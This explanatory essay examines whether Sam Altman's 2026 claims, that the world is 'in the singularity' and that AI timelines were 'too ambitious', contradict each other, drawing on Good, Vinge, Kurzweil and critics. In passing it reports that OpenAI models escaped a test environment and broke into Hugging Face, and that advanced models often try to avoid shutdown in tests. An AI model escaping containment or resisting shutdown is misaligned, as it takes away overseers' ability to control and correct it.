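# Sam Altman's 2026 remarks on the singularity and on AI timelines, and whether they conflict

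## The two interviews and the question they raise

In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave two podcast interviews, released four weeks apart. In the first, he said that the world was now in the singularity, a word for the stage at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer keep up. In the second, he said that he and others in the industry had been too ambitious on timelines because the economy has so much inertia. The remarks seem to conflict because he first described a great change as already here and then seemed to admit that it was late. Whether they do depends largely on whether each remark was about how fast AI gains abilities or how fast people and firms adopt it.

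### Altman, OpenAI and the weight of a forecast

Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches startups, from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), was to build general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity. The company is best known for ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. It also makes Codex, an agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Codex mainly writes software. By August 2026 OpenAI had merged ChatGPT and Codex, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, and Altman wanted other companies to build their own products on OpenAI's models.

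Investors have reason to listen to Altman because OpenAI buys computing power years before it knows what customers will pay for the results. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, an openly hostile article, puts the company's spending commitments up to 2030 at close to $1 trillion, and its computing bill for 2026 at $50 billion against revenue of roughly $25 billion. These figures are best read as orders of magnitude, but with commitments on that scale, OpenAI needs to be right both that its models will become as able as it expects and that customers will then pay for them soon enough to cover its bills. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. The wider market also has a stake, since ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes both the stock market and the economy as increasingly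 reliant on AI spending for growth. Altman speaks to investors directly. In March 2026 he appeared at an infrastructure summit held by the asset manager BlackRock, an event Lichtenberg (2026) covered for Fortune in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*.

Financial markets also influence Altman. According to *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*, in the newsletter Podcast Alpha (2026), Altman said in the July interview that he had bought too little computing power because he "got psyched out by the financial markets."

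Governments listen because they must decide what to regulate, and when. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to share their products with the federal government for evaluation before a wider release. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in the last week of July OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington on a new model, Astra, which the company said had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Such officials depend on the laboratories for much of what they know about unreleased systems. Central bankers have also listened to Altman. A photograph accompanying Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (2025) shows him speaking at a Federal Reserve conference.

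Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, that hundreds of millions of people were relying on ChatGPT every day by June 2025. Two days after the July interview, the breakfast programme Good Morning America covered his remark about the singularity (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence*, 2026). Such remarks can frighten people as well as excite them. In *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins only have themselves to blame*, Maney (2026) held the heads of the AI companies responsible for a scare then running through the economy.

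Altman is not a neutral forecaster. He sees unreleased models and internal plans that outsiders do not, which is a good reason to take him seriously on capability, but he also leads a company whose value depends on what people believe about the future of AI. The newsletter Faster, Please, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and read his 2025 essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs forecasts*, discussed the softer predictions of Altman and of Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, alongside the two companies' plans to sell shares. Altman's interest is a reason to check what he says against other evidence, but it cannot settle what he meant.

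### The two programmes

The first interview appeared on 25 July 2026 on Relentless, a podcast in which Ti Morse talks mostly to founders of technology and manufacturing companies. In the nearly 70-minute episode, *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup* (Morse, 2026), Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity."

The second interview appeared on 23 August 2026 on the podcast of David Senra, who also interviews people who have built companies. The date comes from the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026), published that evening. In the interview, Altman said "we've all been too ambitious on timelines."

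Both conversations were largely about how to build a company, and Altman was not presenting a dated forecast in either. A word used in passing in a long talk about business is less precise than the same word in a technical paper. It would be unfair to hold him to a textbook definition he never adopted, but too generous to pick a definition afterwards just because it makes the two remarks agree.

### What the terms mean

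The singularity, in the classical sense, is the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or follow events. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described the idea in a 1993 essay. A rough comparison is a driver who can read fewer road signs as the car speeds up, until they all blur. The road continues, but the signs no longer help the driver decide where to turn.

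The classical definition of the singularity has two parts, a cause (machines that improve themselves) and an effect (people who cannot keep up), and journalists explaining Altman's remarks have tended to give only one of them. ABC News describes the singularity as a threshold at which the technology can improve itself. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the point where change driven by AI happens faster than people can follow. The difference matters because someone could sincerely believe that the cause is already at work and that the effect, for most people, is still some way off.

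Writers also disagree on how sudden the singularity would be. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the term, predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of people and computers around 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes Kurzweil's version as an unmistakable break and contrasts it with Altman's, in which the change begins while people are still in control and daily life still seems normal. Altman's 2025 essay described a "takeoff" that had already started. Fortune (2025) explains that in AI circles, takeoff means the moment AI begins to improve itself, and that people disagree over whether it would be fast or slow. The magazine placed Altman among those who expect it to be slow, or at least fairly slow.

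**Recursive self-improvement** is AI building better AI, which then builds better AI, with little or no human direction. A machinist who uses a lathe to make parts for a more accurate lathe is doing something similar, except that a person designs and checks every new machine. The process would be fully recursive if each lathe designed and built the next one without the machinist.

Arithmetic shows why the idea leads people to talk of a singularity. Suppose an AI system needs twelve months to build its successor, which works twice as fast and needs only six months to build the next, and so on. The waits add up to 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months, so on paper an endless series of generations fits into two years. Mathematicians use the word singularity for a point like the two-year mark, where a formula stops giving a finite answer. If instead every generation takes twelve months and is twice as able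 as the last, progress is still extremely fast, but no such point ever comes. Evidence of rapid improvement is therefore not automatically evidence of a singularity in the strict sense.

Real laboratories follow neither pattern exactly, because chips, electricity and experiments take time. In early August 2026, between the two interviews, Axios reported that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement. AI had begun to automate parts of the research, but people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

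**Capability** is what an AI system can do when tested or used, regardless of how many people use it. **Adoption** is how many people and firms use AI, how much they use it, and how far they change their work to suit it. For example, an accounting firm with forty employees might buy an agent that can match a month's invoices to payments in a few minutes, and give everyone a login. But the firm's procedures still require a clerk to enter each invoice by hand and a partner to sign a printed sheet, so the clerks work as before and occasionally ask the agent to polish an email. The tool is highly capable, and the firm has fully adopted it if adoption is measured by logins, but the tool has saved hardly any hours of work.

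In the August interview, Altman gave himself as an example of the same thing. He said he has Codex but still works through his inbox much as he has for 20 years. National figures have the same problem as the forty logins. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) cites a survey in which almost 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. That figure counts everyone who uses the tools at all, many of whom may work exactly as they did before.

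Economists and businesspeople often speak of economic inertia, the tendency of people and firms to keep their habits, tools and suppliers after something better appears. For example, a household may stay with the same insurer for years although a rival offers the same cover for less.

**Two kinds of timeline.** A capability timeline forecasts when AI will be able to do something, and a disruption timeline forecasts when its effects on the economy will appear. With electric cars, one forecast might give the year when a car with a 500-kilometre range goes on sale, and another the year when half the cars on the road are electric. The first forecast can be correct to the month while the second event happens a decade late, because drivers keep their old cars until they wear out.

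A disruption date is, in effect, a capability date plus a delay for adoption. Disruption can therefore come later than expected because the technology arrived late, because people were slow to adopt it, or both. Someone who says only that "timelines" were too ambitious could mean any of these.

### Contradiction and clash of tone

Two remarks contradict each other only if they cannot both be true in the senses the speaker gave them. A difference in tone is not enough. Suppose a railway manager triumphantly announces on Monday that a new line is open, then concedes on Friday that passenger forecasts were far too high. The manager's mood has changed, but both statements can be true. If the manager had instead said on Friday, just as cheerfully, that the line would open next year, the two statements would contradict each other.

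Altman's two remarks differ in tone, but whether they differ in substance depends on what "singularity" and "timelines" mean. If he meant in July that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in August that offices and customers were changing slowly, both remarks can be true. Gizmodo read the August remark in roughly that way, as a comment on how long AI will take to become as mainstream as Google's search engine or the iPhone. If in July he meant the singularity in its full classical sense, with society at large already unable to follow events, that is much harder to reconcile with his August account of an economy in which people "keep doing the same things".

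The August admission may also have covered capability timelines. Even that reading, which would look the most damaging, would not by itself produce a contradiction. A host who expected guests at six and greets them at eight can truthfully say both that they are here and that the forecast was wrong. The two remarks would contradict each other only if the August one implied that what Altman had declared present in July was still in the future.

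The two remarks could be consistent and still be false. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argue that Altman is wrong about the singularity. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, also doubts that it has come. They may be right even if the remarks are compatible. But if both remarks are true in the senses Altman intended, they cannot contradict each other, so facts about AI can help settle whether they conflict.

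The words around each remark are the most direct evidence of what Altman meant. His other forecasts help check that reading by showing whether he has used the same terms consistently. In December 2026, for instance, he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity", which seems inconsistent with having entered it five months earlier. Economic theory and the history of earlier technologies bear on whether fast capability growth and slow adoption can coexist for long, or whether one must soon change the pace of the other. Tests of AI systems and the laboratories' own records bear on the July remark, while surveys, sales figures and employment data bear on the August one. Each kind of data is only weak evidence about the other remark, so a flat employment figure, for example, reveals little about what the newest model can do.

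## What Altman said in July about the singularity

Altman made the remark about 17 minutes into the Relentless episode. ABC News quotes him as saying "We're now, like, in the singularity", and Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes his next sentence as "This is the moment." Published versions differ in small details, such as whether they use "we're" or "we are". Altman used the present tense in both sentences and attached no condition to either.

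Altman then explained that he meant "the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table", in conversations that were "very not-serious". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, those conversations took place a decade earlier and were about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and neither Altman nor his colleagues expected to see it themselves. So Altman was comparing the present with what he used to expect. Because he once joked about superintelligence and now runs a company that is trying to build it, he could well call this "the moment" without meaning that superintelligence already exists.

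Altman then qualified the claim, adding that no single moment is the tipping point. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* also reports that he described a gradual move into the singularity. That description fits a little awkwardly with "This is the moment", unless "moment" means a period, as in "the political moment".

Altman then said he had waited for this his whole life and that it would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". He used the present tense for the singularity itself ("we're now" in it) and the future tense for its benefits ("going to be"). People rarely choose tenses carefully in a long conversation, but the change suggests that even in July he placed most of the benefits in the future.

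Altman also feared that a small number of companies or people would decide to control the technology on everybody else's behalf, according to The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*, a set of notes for startup founders by someone who watched the whole interview. His remedy was to make AI cheap and spread it widely. He called some of the futures that other companies describe "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. He named no company, but Al Jazeera pointed to Anthropic, which in June had asked the leading laboratories to work out a coordinated way to pause development. Altman's warning is also a sales argument, because his remedy involves distributing his own company's product widely.

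Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Most reports of Altman's remark also mentioned this disclosure.

### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil meant

The idea of the singularity is older than the term's use in AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published an essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people ever needed to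 make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis in a paper summarised by Riley Harris. According to Harris, the hypothesis depends on each round of self-improvement leaving the system better equipped for the next. Otherwise, machines would still improve, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

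According to Quiggin's *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the word "singularity" apparently came from discussions between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. Vernor Vinge did much to popularise it. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* quotes his 1993 prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". The thirty years ended in 2023, although elsewhere in his essay Vinge allowed until 2030. Good had concentrated on the mechanism, whereas Vinge cared more about the effect on people. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter include the loss of human control in their paraphrase of Vinge's definition, in an article that the University of Sydney also ran as *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Vinge expected warning signs before the singularity, including the automation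 of jobs at higher and higher levels.

Ray Kurzweil forecasts the Singularity for 2045, when he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The AI he expects in 2029 is only a milestone on the way, though it should be able to "do everything that any human being can do", in words that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes. His reasoning also differs from Good's. Quiggin, an economist who reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005 and republished the review in October 2026, identifies its key as Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil extended that curve until computers equalled and then surpassed the human mind.

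### Where Altman's sense departs from theirs

Good's process starts only once a machine can outdo every person at every kind of intellectual work. Altman did not claim in the July passage that such a machine exists. In 2025, according to Al Jazeera, he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence across the board by 2030, so by his own forecast Good's condition might still have been up to four years away. He did say on the podcast that for the first time in more than a decade he had been thinking about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence. That shows how sure he is that superintelligence is coming, but he could think about what follows it before it arrives.

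Altman differs from Vinge mainly on control, and his worry shows this more clearly than his optimism does. He fears that a handful of companies will control AI, which assumes that companies can control it. In Vinge's singularity nobody can, so it no longer matters which firm is in charge. The two differ less on prediction. According to The VC Corner, the interview's advice to founders was to plan forward from a few convictions rather than backward from a fixed picture of the world in twenty years. Someone who thinks this way can no longer foresee the distant future but still expects to be able to plan for the near one, which is perhaps a mild form of what Vinge described.

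Altman places the singularity nearly two decades earlier than Kurzweil did. He said nothing about merging with machines, and he used the word for the beginning of the process, whereas Kurzweil reserved it for the end. This difference seems to cause most of the disagreement. All three older writers treat the singularity as something the growth of AI leads up to, while Altman treats it as a period that includes that growth.

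Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Sean O hEigeartaigh, a research professor at the University of Cambridge, told Al Jazeera that Hassabis had it about right and that Altman did not. O hEigeartaigh uses the word in its older sense, for AI that transforms civilisation in ways people cannot predict or control, most likely by rapidly designing its own successors. "We aren't there yet," he concluded. But he also pointed to AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics, AI's increasing role in programming, and new large-scale threats to cybersecurity. Altman could have accepted all of these, so he and O hEigeartaigh disagree to a considerable extent about what the word means.

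A word that can apply to anything conveys nothing. "Night" has a vague boundary but is still useful, because noon is clearly not night. Altman gave no comparable case for the singularity, since he didn't describe how the world would have looked in July 2026 if it had not begun. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that, on Altman's view, each new thing AI learns to do could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, was harsher. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes his complaint that none of the executives making such claims "has actually defined what they mean".

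The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared entering the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon, the line beyond which nothing can return, without noticing any change. Altman had used the same image in his 2025 essay, where, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity'* (2026) notes, he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". The comparison seems to help Altman, since it suggests the world might enter the singularity unnoticed, but it does not fit his July remark that there is no tipping point. An event horizon has an exact location even if the traveller feels nothing there, so the claim to have crossed it is either true or false, whereas if there is no tipping point, there is no line to cross.

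### Frozen models and borrowed goals

Riemer and Peter think Altman is wrong under any serious definition, mainly because large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, don't keep learning after training. During training, a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights until the model's predictions improve. After that, the weights stay fixed. A model that spends three days on a hard task is unchanged at the end, and between prompts it is, in their phrase, "just a static mathematical object". To get a better model, a company must run another training process, with fresh data that people have selected, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy.

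This accurately describes the models Riemer and Peter discuss, and it has practical consequences. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but counts the lack of continual learning as a real gap. He compares working with current AI to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The lack of continual learning is less successful as an argument against the singularity. Good's machine only has to design a better machine, and it can do that without changing itself while it runs, just as an engineer can design a more powerful engine without becoming stronger. A model with frozen weights can write the software that trains its successor, and if the successor is better at writing such software, that is a step in the process Good described.

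Riemer and Peter partly anticipate this. They accept that models already generate training data, adjust prompts and write code for the software around them, but reply that all of this still happens inside a loop that people start. That is the better objection, and its strength depends on how much it matters who starts the loop.

They also object to the word "surpass". They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, and that no single scale can measure both a person and a machine. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can manage. But Good's definition does not need a single scale. A machine that did better than every person at every intellectual task would surpass people however the tasks were weighted. AI's uneven record does show that no such machine existed when they wrote, which is a sound reason to reject the claim in Good's sense.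 It has less force against Altman, who had not claimed that such a machine existed. AI would also not need to be good at everything to speed up AI research, only at AI research itself.

Brian Jackson, the consultant Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that losing control of AI would be one part of the singularity and that the other would be an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. He saw no such AI, since OpenAI's models were still pursuing a task that people had assigned and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Marcus made a similar point about shutdown. Their observation seems correct for the summer of 2026, but confidence in shutdown may not last, since O hEigeartaigh reports that the most advanced models frequently try to avoid it in tests.

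Jackson's argument may not refute Altman, because Jackson requires AI to have independent goals and Good's mechanism works without them. If a laboratory tells its models to build a better model and they do, the improvement is just as real even though the goal came from people. The same answer applies to Riemer and Peter's remark that an agent's goal has to come from outside the model with every cycle of prompting. Jackson's requirement is a good test of whether AI has become an independent power in the world, but Altman spoke as though it had not.

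### The laboratory as the thing that improves

The best defence of Altman is to read "itself" in "AI that improves itself" as a whole laboratory, including its researchers, chips and current models. The models help write the code, run the experiments and prepare the data for the next generation, which then does the same work better. The laboratory therefore improves its own ability to improve, although each model in it is frozen and does not improve itself.

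Altman did not say this. ABC News opened its report by attributing a claim about self-improvement to him, but the claim came from the reporter's definition of the singularity, and none of the words ABC quotes mention it. Fortune had observed that in his 2025 essay he was not yet talking about fully automated self-improvement. In December 2026, Stanciuc reports, he said he did not have high confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. He wanted the laboratories to agree on limits to it, which people do not usually propose for a process that is already complete. Others can therefore use the laboratory argument to defend him, and it fits his words better than the claim that the full process was under way in July.

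The argument would first have to show that the models speed up research. Counting how much code they write is not enough, because a laboratory can produce twice as much code and make the same discoveries. A better test would be to compare how long the next real advance took with how long it would have taken without AI.

The gain also has to compound. An AI that doubles the pace of research only once is a very good tool, comparable to a faster computer. Good's intelligence explosion requires each generation of AI to speed up work on the next by more than the last one did. Thorstad doubts that this can continue for long, partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances.

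Any step that AI cannot speed up also limits how quickly a laboratory can produce new generations of AI. Suppose a new generation takes twelve months, with nine spent on programming and analysis and three on a training run that depends on the supply of chips. Suppose too that each generation doubles the speed of the programming and analysis but leaves the training run unchanged. The second generation then takes 4.5 + 3 = 7.5 months, the third 5.25, and the fourth a little over four. The wait keeps shrinking but never falls below three months. The laboratory would end up producing almost four generations a year, but it could never produce infinitely many in a finite time.

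People may be one of the slow steps, which makes Riemer and Peter's objection about the loop stronger here. As long as researchers choose the goals and check the results before the next round begins, the process cannot get far ahead of them, because it has to wait for them. But researchers can approve work they no longer understand, and then their role in the loop is mostly a formality. So we need to know which errors the person starting each round could still catch, not just that a person starts it.

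The first of these findings, that AI is noticeably speeding up AI development, might be enough for a singularity in Altman's loose sense of the word. Good's sense would require all of them, and Vinge's would also require evidence that people outside the laboratories had lost the ability to follow or steer events.

### What the remark covers

Altman was fairly definite about research in the July interview. According to The VC Corner, his clearest example was mathematics, where a model had solved a decades-old open problem in days. He compared AI to a genie that is close to granting enormous requests, and he worried about the stage after the wish comes true, when people are unsure what they have unlocked. These remarks make a strong claim about AI's capability for discovery in general, but they do not by themselves establish that AI has begun to advance AI research.

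The interview contains less about ordinary life. According to the newsletter, Altman described very young startups that can now do what once took far longer, but the newsletter gives the comparison inconsistently. In one place a two-week-old company does a year's work, and in another a ten-week-old company outbuilds one that needed a decade. The general idea is presumably his, but the numbers are not reliable. Even taken at face value, the claim is about small new firms whose founders use AI for everything, not hospitals, schools or large companies with long-established habits.

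Altman said little about the economy as a whole. He gave no figure for growth or productivity and no date by which most firms would have changed how they work, and we could be "in the singularity," as he used the phrase, while all of these remain unsettled. According to The VC Corner's paraphrase, he said that most jobs will adapt better than people fear, except in mathematics, where the capability had arrived faster than the field could absorb it. If the paraphrase is accurate, Altman was already distinguishing between what AI can do and how quickly people can absorb it in the same conversation in which he announced the singularity.

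## What Altman said in August about timelines

Altman made the admission about timelines while answering a question about a forecast by Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Senra had interviewed Lütke earlier in the year. Metacast's *Tobi Lütke, Shopify* (2026) dates that episode to 18 January and lists a chapter on AI in "2026 and Beyond". In August, Senra told Altman that Lütke expected every business to be up for grabs in 2026. According to Senra, Lütke thought somebody would build an AI-native Shopify, meaning one designed around AI from the start, and intended to do it himself. He was rebuilding the product himself at night to find out what he would do if he were starting from scratch.

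A business is up for grabs when a newcomer could take its customers, even if no one has yet. Lütke's claim was therefore weaker than a prediction that AI would overturn every business within the year. Altman still had doubts. According to a Chinese translation of the interview from the technology site Huxiu (2026), he first praised Lütke as usually six to eight months ahead of other chief executives. He then said he was not sure about 2026 and "might disagree with him a little bit there."

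Senra asked whether every industry would be up for grabs in the longer run. Altman replied that many software businesses were, but not literally every industry. He expected some businesses that have almost nothing to do with AI to become more valuable, because people will want authentic experiences and will care more about things like sport.

When Senra asked why, Altman went back to 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. He had expected much more disruption to follow very quickly, with the software business open for anyone to take right away, but he had been wrong about the speed. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said. People keep buying from the same company and using their tools in the same way. He was grateful for this inertia and called it a positive in many ways, because it would make the transition "smoother and slower". He added, "But I think it means we've all been too ambitious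 on timelines."

Published versions of this passage differ, sometimes in ways that affect its meaning. Windows Central includes the recollection about GPT-4 and the phrase "in terms of the speed". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time* and TechSpot start the quotation later, at "I think I was wrong about a few things", so they don't show which forecast had failed. Gizmodo also puts an ellipsis straight after "timelines", where TechSpot has a full stop.

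Huxiu's translation includes another sentence at that point, in which Altman calls AI one of the most incredible technologies people have ever invented but says society and the economy will adapt more slowly. If he said this, he clearly separated the technology from its adoption. But the sentence doesn't appear in TechSpot or in The Next Web, which gives the fullest account in English, and Huxiu's text is an edited translation that smooths the conversation in other places too. Gizmodo's ellipsis suggests only that Altman kept talking. The sentence supports reading his admission as one about adoption, but that reading should not depend on it.

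### What the admission covers

Several outlets narrowed "we've all" to the AI industry. it-daily's *Sam Altman on AI Transformation*, for instance, reports that Altman admitted the industry had overestimated the speed of social and economic change. Altman didn't limit the phrase that way, though he did specify the industry elsewhere in the interview, when he said "We have not as a field done a very good job" of explaining AI's benefits. He had also just been discussing the forecast of a man who sells software to shopkeepers and does not run an AI laboratory. He probably meant, loosely, everyone who had expected AI to upend business quickly. Taken literally, the phrase unfairly includes people who didn't make Altman's mistake, like Gary Marcus, who had spent years telling the industry that its forecasts were inflated.

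"Timelines" is the more important word. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn ran a headline saying roughly that AI's development timetable was not that fast. This makes Altman's admission sound as if it were about the technology, although the summary under the headline correctly mentions GPT-4 and the software industry. The French site Developpez.com instead reported, in *Je pense que j'avais tort, nous avons tous été trop ambitieux*, that Altman blamed the economy's inertia rather than the technology.

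The French reading is better. The only failed forecast Altman described was about what would happen to software companies, which makes it a disruption timeline. The reason he gave also fits only that kind of forecast, because customers' habits can delay the sale of a model without making it worse at mathematics. (Weak sales could slow later models by leaving OpenAI less to spend on chips, but Altman did not make that argument.) The "it" in "it means we've all been too ambitious" refers to the inertia he had just described, so he based his conclusion about timelines on how people behave.

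According to The Next Web, Altman also said in the same interview that he thought the best models had roughly caught up with the cleverest people and would soon overtake them. He is unlikely to have said this if he had just lost confidence in the pace of the technology. He did not become more cautious soon afterwards, either. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra gives anyone who wants a company "genius-level employees in every area of expertise".

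The wider reading has some support. People who work on AI often use "timelines" to mean the date when AI will match or surpass human beings, and Altman certainly knows that usage. The interview also covered a famous error about that date. According to the newsletter The AI Corner, Senra and Altman discussed how Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, two founders of computer science, talked about thinking machines at Bell Labs in the 1940s and expected computers to be smarter than people by roughly 1955. The newsletter treats this as the same mistake Altman admitted in his own forecast about GPT-4, that of being right about what would happen but wrong about when. But Shannon and Turing were wrong about when the machines would exist, while Altman was complaining that customers had carried on as before once the machine arrived.

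His forecast about GPT-4, however, assumed that the model, or something built on it soon afterwards, would be good enough to let newcomers compete in the software business. Perhaps GPT-4 was not. Companies that kept their software suppliers in 2023 could not yet have switched to rivals built by the agents of 2026. Some of the delay that Altman attributed to inertia may therefore have been time the technology needed to become good enough. He did not consider this possibility, at least in the published accounts. It would mean that he had been too optimistic about GPT-4 as well as about customers, but it would not cast doubt on what he said in July about the models of 2026.

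The Next Web pointed out that Altman did not say how far off the timelines now are, or which of OpenAI's own forecasts he considers wrong. "Too ambitious" could mean a delay of two years or of twenty. He had also given no exact date for the disruption he expected after GPT-4, saying only that it would come very quickly, so his error is hard to measure beyond the three years that had already passed. He evidently still expected some economic effects soon, because in the same conversation he made a similarly loose forecast that "we are about to see" the greatest boom ever in people starting smaller businesses.

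### Habits, suppliers and the missing iPhone

Altman gave several reasons for the delay. Some lie with the people who use AI and some with the companies that make it.

Habit is the clearest cause on the users' side, and Altman's main example was his own working day. He still scrolls through his inbox for the least painful email to open, pastes text between messaging apps and keeps a to-do list, although Codex could do much of this faster. He said that something in his mind has encoded the idea that this kind of activity "is what it means to work". If asked, he would sincerely say that he dislikes working this way. In Huxiu's translation, he adds that his behaviour makes no sense unless he secretly likes the old way or gets some satisfaction from it.

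Lack of skill cannot be the explanation in his case. Ten months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him before an audience, and the summary of that episode, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), lists "why he's not worried about teaching normies to use AI" among its topics. He may have been right about that and yet have underestimated the problem, since people can know how to use a tool and still not use it.

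Altman spoke of his "revealed preference", an economists' term for what people's choices, rather than their statements, show about what they want. But a choice does not show the reason behind it. Suppose Codex drafts a reply in ten seconds and Altman then needs two minutes to check that it promises nothing he would regret. If he could have written the reply himself in ninety seconds, doing it by hand is the sensible choice, but an observer could not distinguish it from habit.

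He also told the story of Blockbuster, a chain of video shops that he used to drive past on the way to school. People kept going there after Netflix began posting DVDs to their homes, and he took this as a sign that changing behaviour is "much harder than the tech nerds realize". (TechSpot attributes the story to Senra and says Altman agreed, but The Next Web and Huxiu both attribute it to Altman.) The example is weaker than it seems. Some customers no doubt went to Blockbuster out of habit, but others went because they wanted a film that evening, and a DVD ordered by post would take a day or more to arrive.

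Loyalty to suppliers also lies on the users' side, and Altman put it under inertia along with personal habit. But a better product may be enough to change a personal habit, while a firm must also pay for the move. Altman could immediately change how he handles email without asking anyone. A firm that has run its payroll on one company's software for ten years has its records in that company's format, staff who know the menus, and a contract with an end date. The manager who renews that contract may have compared the alternatives carefully and decided that moving would cost more than it saved.

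Altman compared AI today with smartphones before the iPhone. In about 2003 he owned a Palm Treo, an early smartphone. He said most of the technology the iPhone later used already existed then, but nobody had yet had the product ideas behind it. He said AI likewise has "all of the technological pieces" but has not had its "iPhone moment", when a product completely changes how people deal with the technology. For now, people use both the ordinary computer and an agent that can operate it for them, and don't know which to use when. "I think this is mostly a product failure," he said.

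This is a substantial concession, because OpenAI makes the products. But the comparison to the Treo, an early smartphone, does not quite support the claim that every piece is in place. Altman thought the missing product ideas mattered more, but in both Huxiu's version and The AI Corner's, he mentions that the Treo also lacked multi-touch, the technology that lets a screen respond to several fingers at once.

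The remaining cause, a lack of context, is harder to classify. Altman said he now feels limited less by the models' intelligence than by "the amount of useful context AI has on me". Context is the information available to a model as it works. He cannot read every message on OpenAI's internal Slack or every customer's account of where ChatGPT helped and where it failed, so he would like an agent that reads all of it and advises him on decisions.

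Part of this is a product problem, since somebody has to build a way for the agent to collect the material. Users and their employers must also agree to hand over private messages and company records. Part of the problem may be a limit on capability. A model that could keep learning from its user would build up much of this context by itself, but current models can't do this, as Bostrom pointed out. Altman did not say that capability was a limit here, but he was careful to call the models quite smart already rather than smart enough, and he said that OpenAI should always try to make them smarter.

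Senra asked Altman what would get him to adopt his own product fully. Altman did not know, but he thought that ingrained habits might change only gradually and that OpenAI needed to build better products to make the move easier. Yet he also said that he puts most of his effort into research and computing power, because he trusts the rest to follow if enough people have access to smart enough models. That is an odd priority for someone who had just called the main obstacle a product failure, though he said that he has good people in charge of products.

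### Whether habit is an excuse

Much of the coverage was unfriendly. Windows Central wrote that Altman "effectively blamed those pesky humans" for not adopting ChatGPT and other AI products. TechSpot wrote that he seemed to blame people's stubbornness, and called his explanation debatable. Developpez.com reported that he had finally admitted the timeline he kept setting was wrong. Gizmodo said he was "backtracking" on the industry's promise of very rapid change. It called even the admission a "camouflaged sales pitch", because his 2025 essay had already presented a slow arrival as reassuring, with people getting used to superintelligence step by step.

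Gizmodo's suspicion is reasonable, since a chief executive who calls a delay "smoother" is presenting a missed forecast as good news. But the admission could still be true. A slower transition may be easier to live through, and Altman may have believed this before it was in his interest to say it.

Others valued the candour. Huxiu, introducing its translation, found the interview notable for its more concrete and restrained judgement of the resistance AI meets in the real economy. It also suggested that Altman's inbox might explain AI's weak effect on productivity better than any national statistic. That is too much to conclude from the working day of one unusual man. The AI Corner thought the inbox story undercut everything else Altman says about how fast adoption should move, but used it to advise founders to remove the old way of working altogether, because people will not give it up while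 it is still there.

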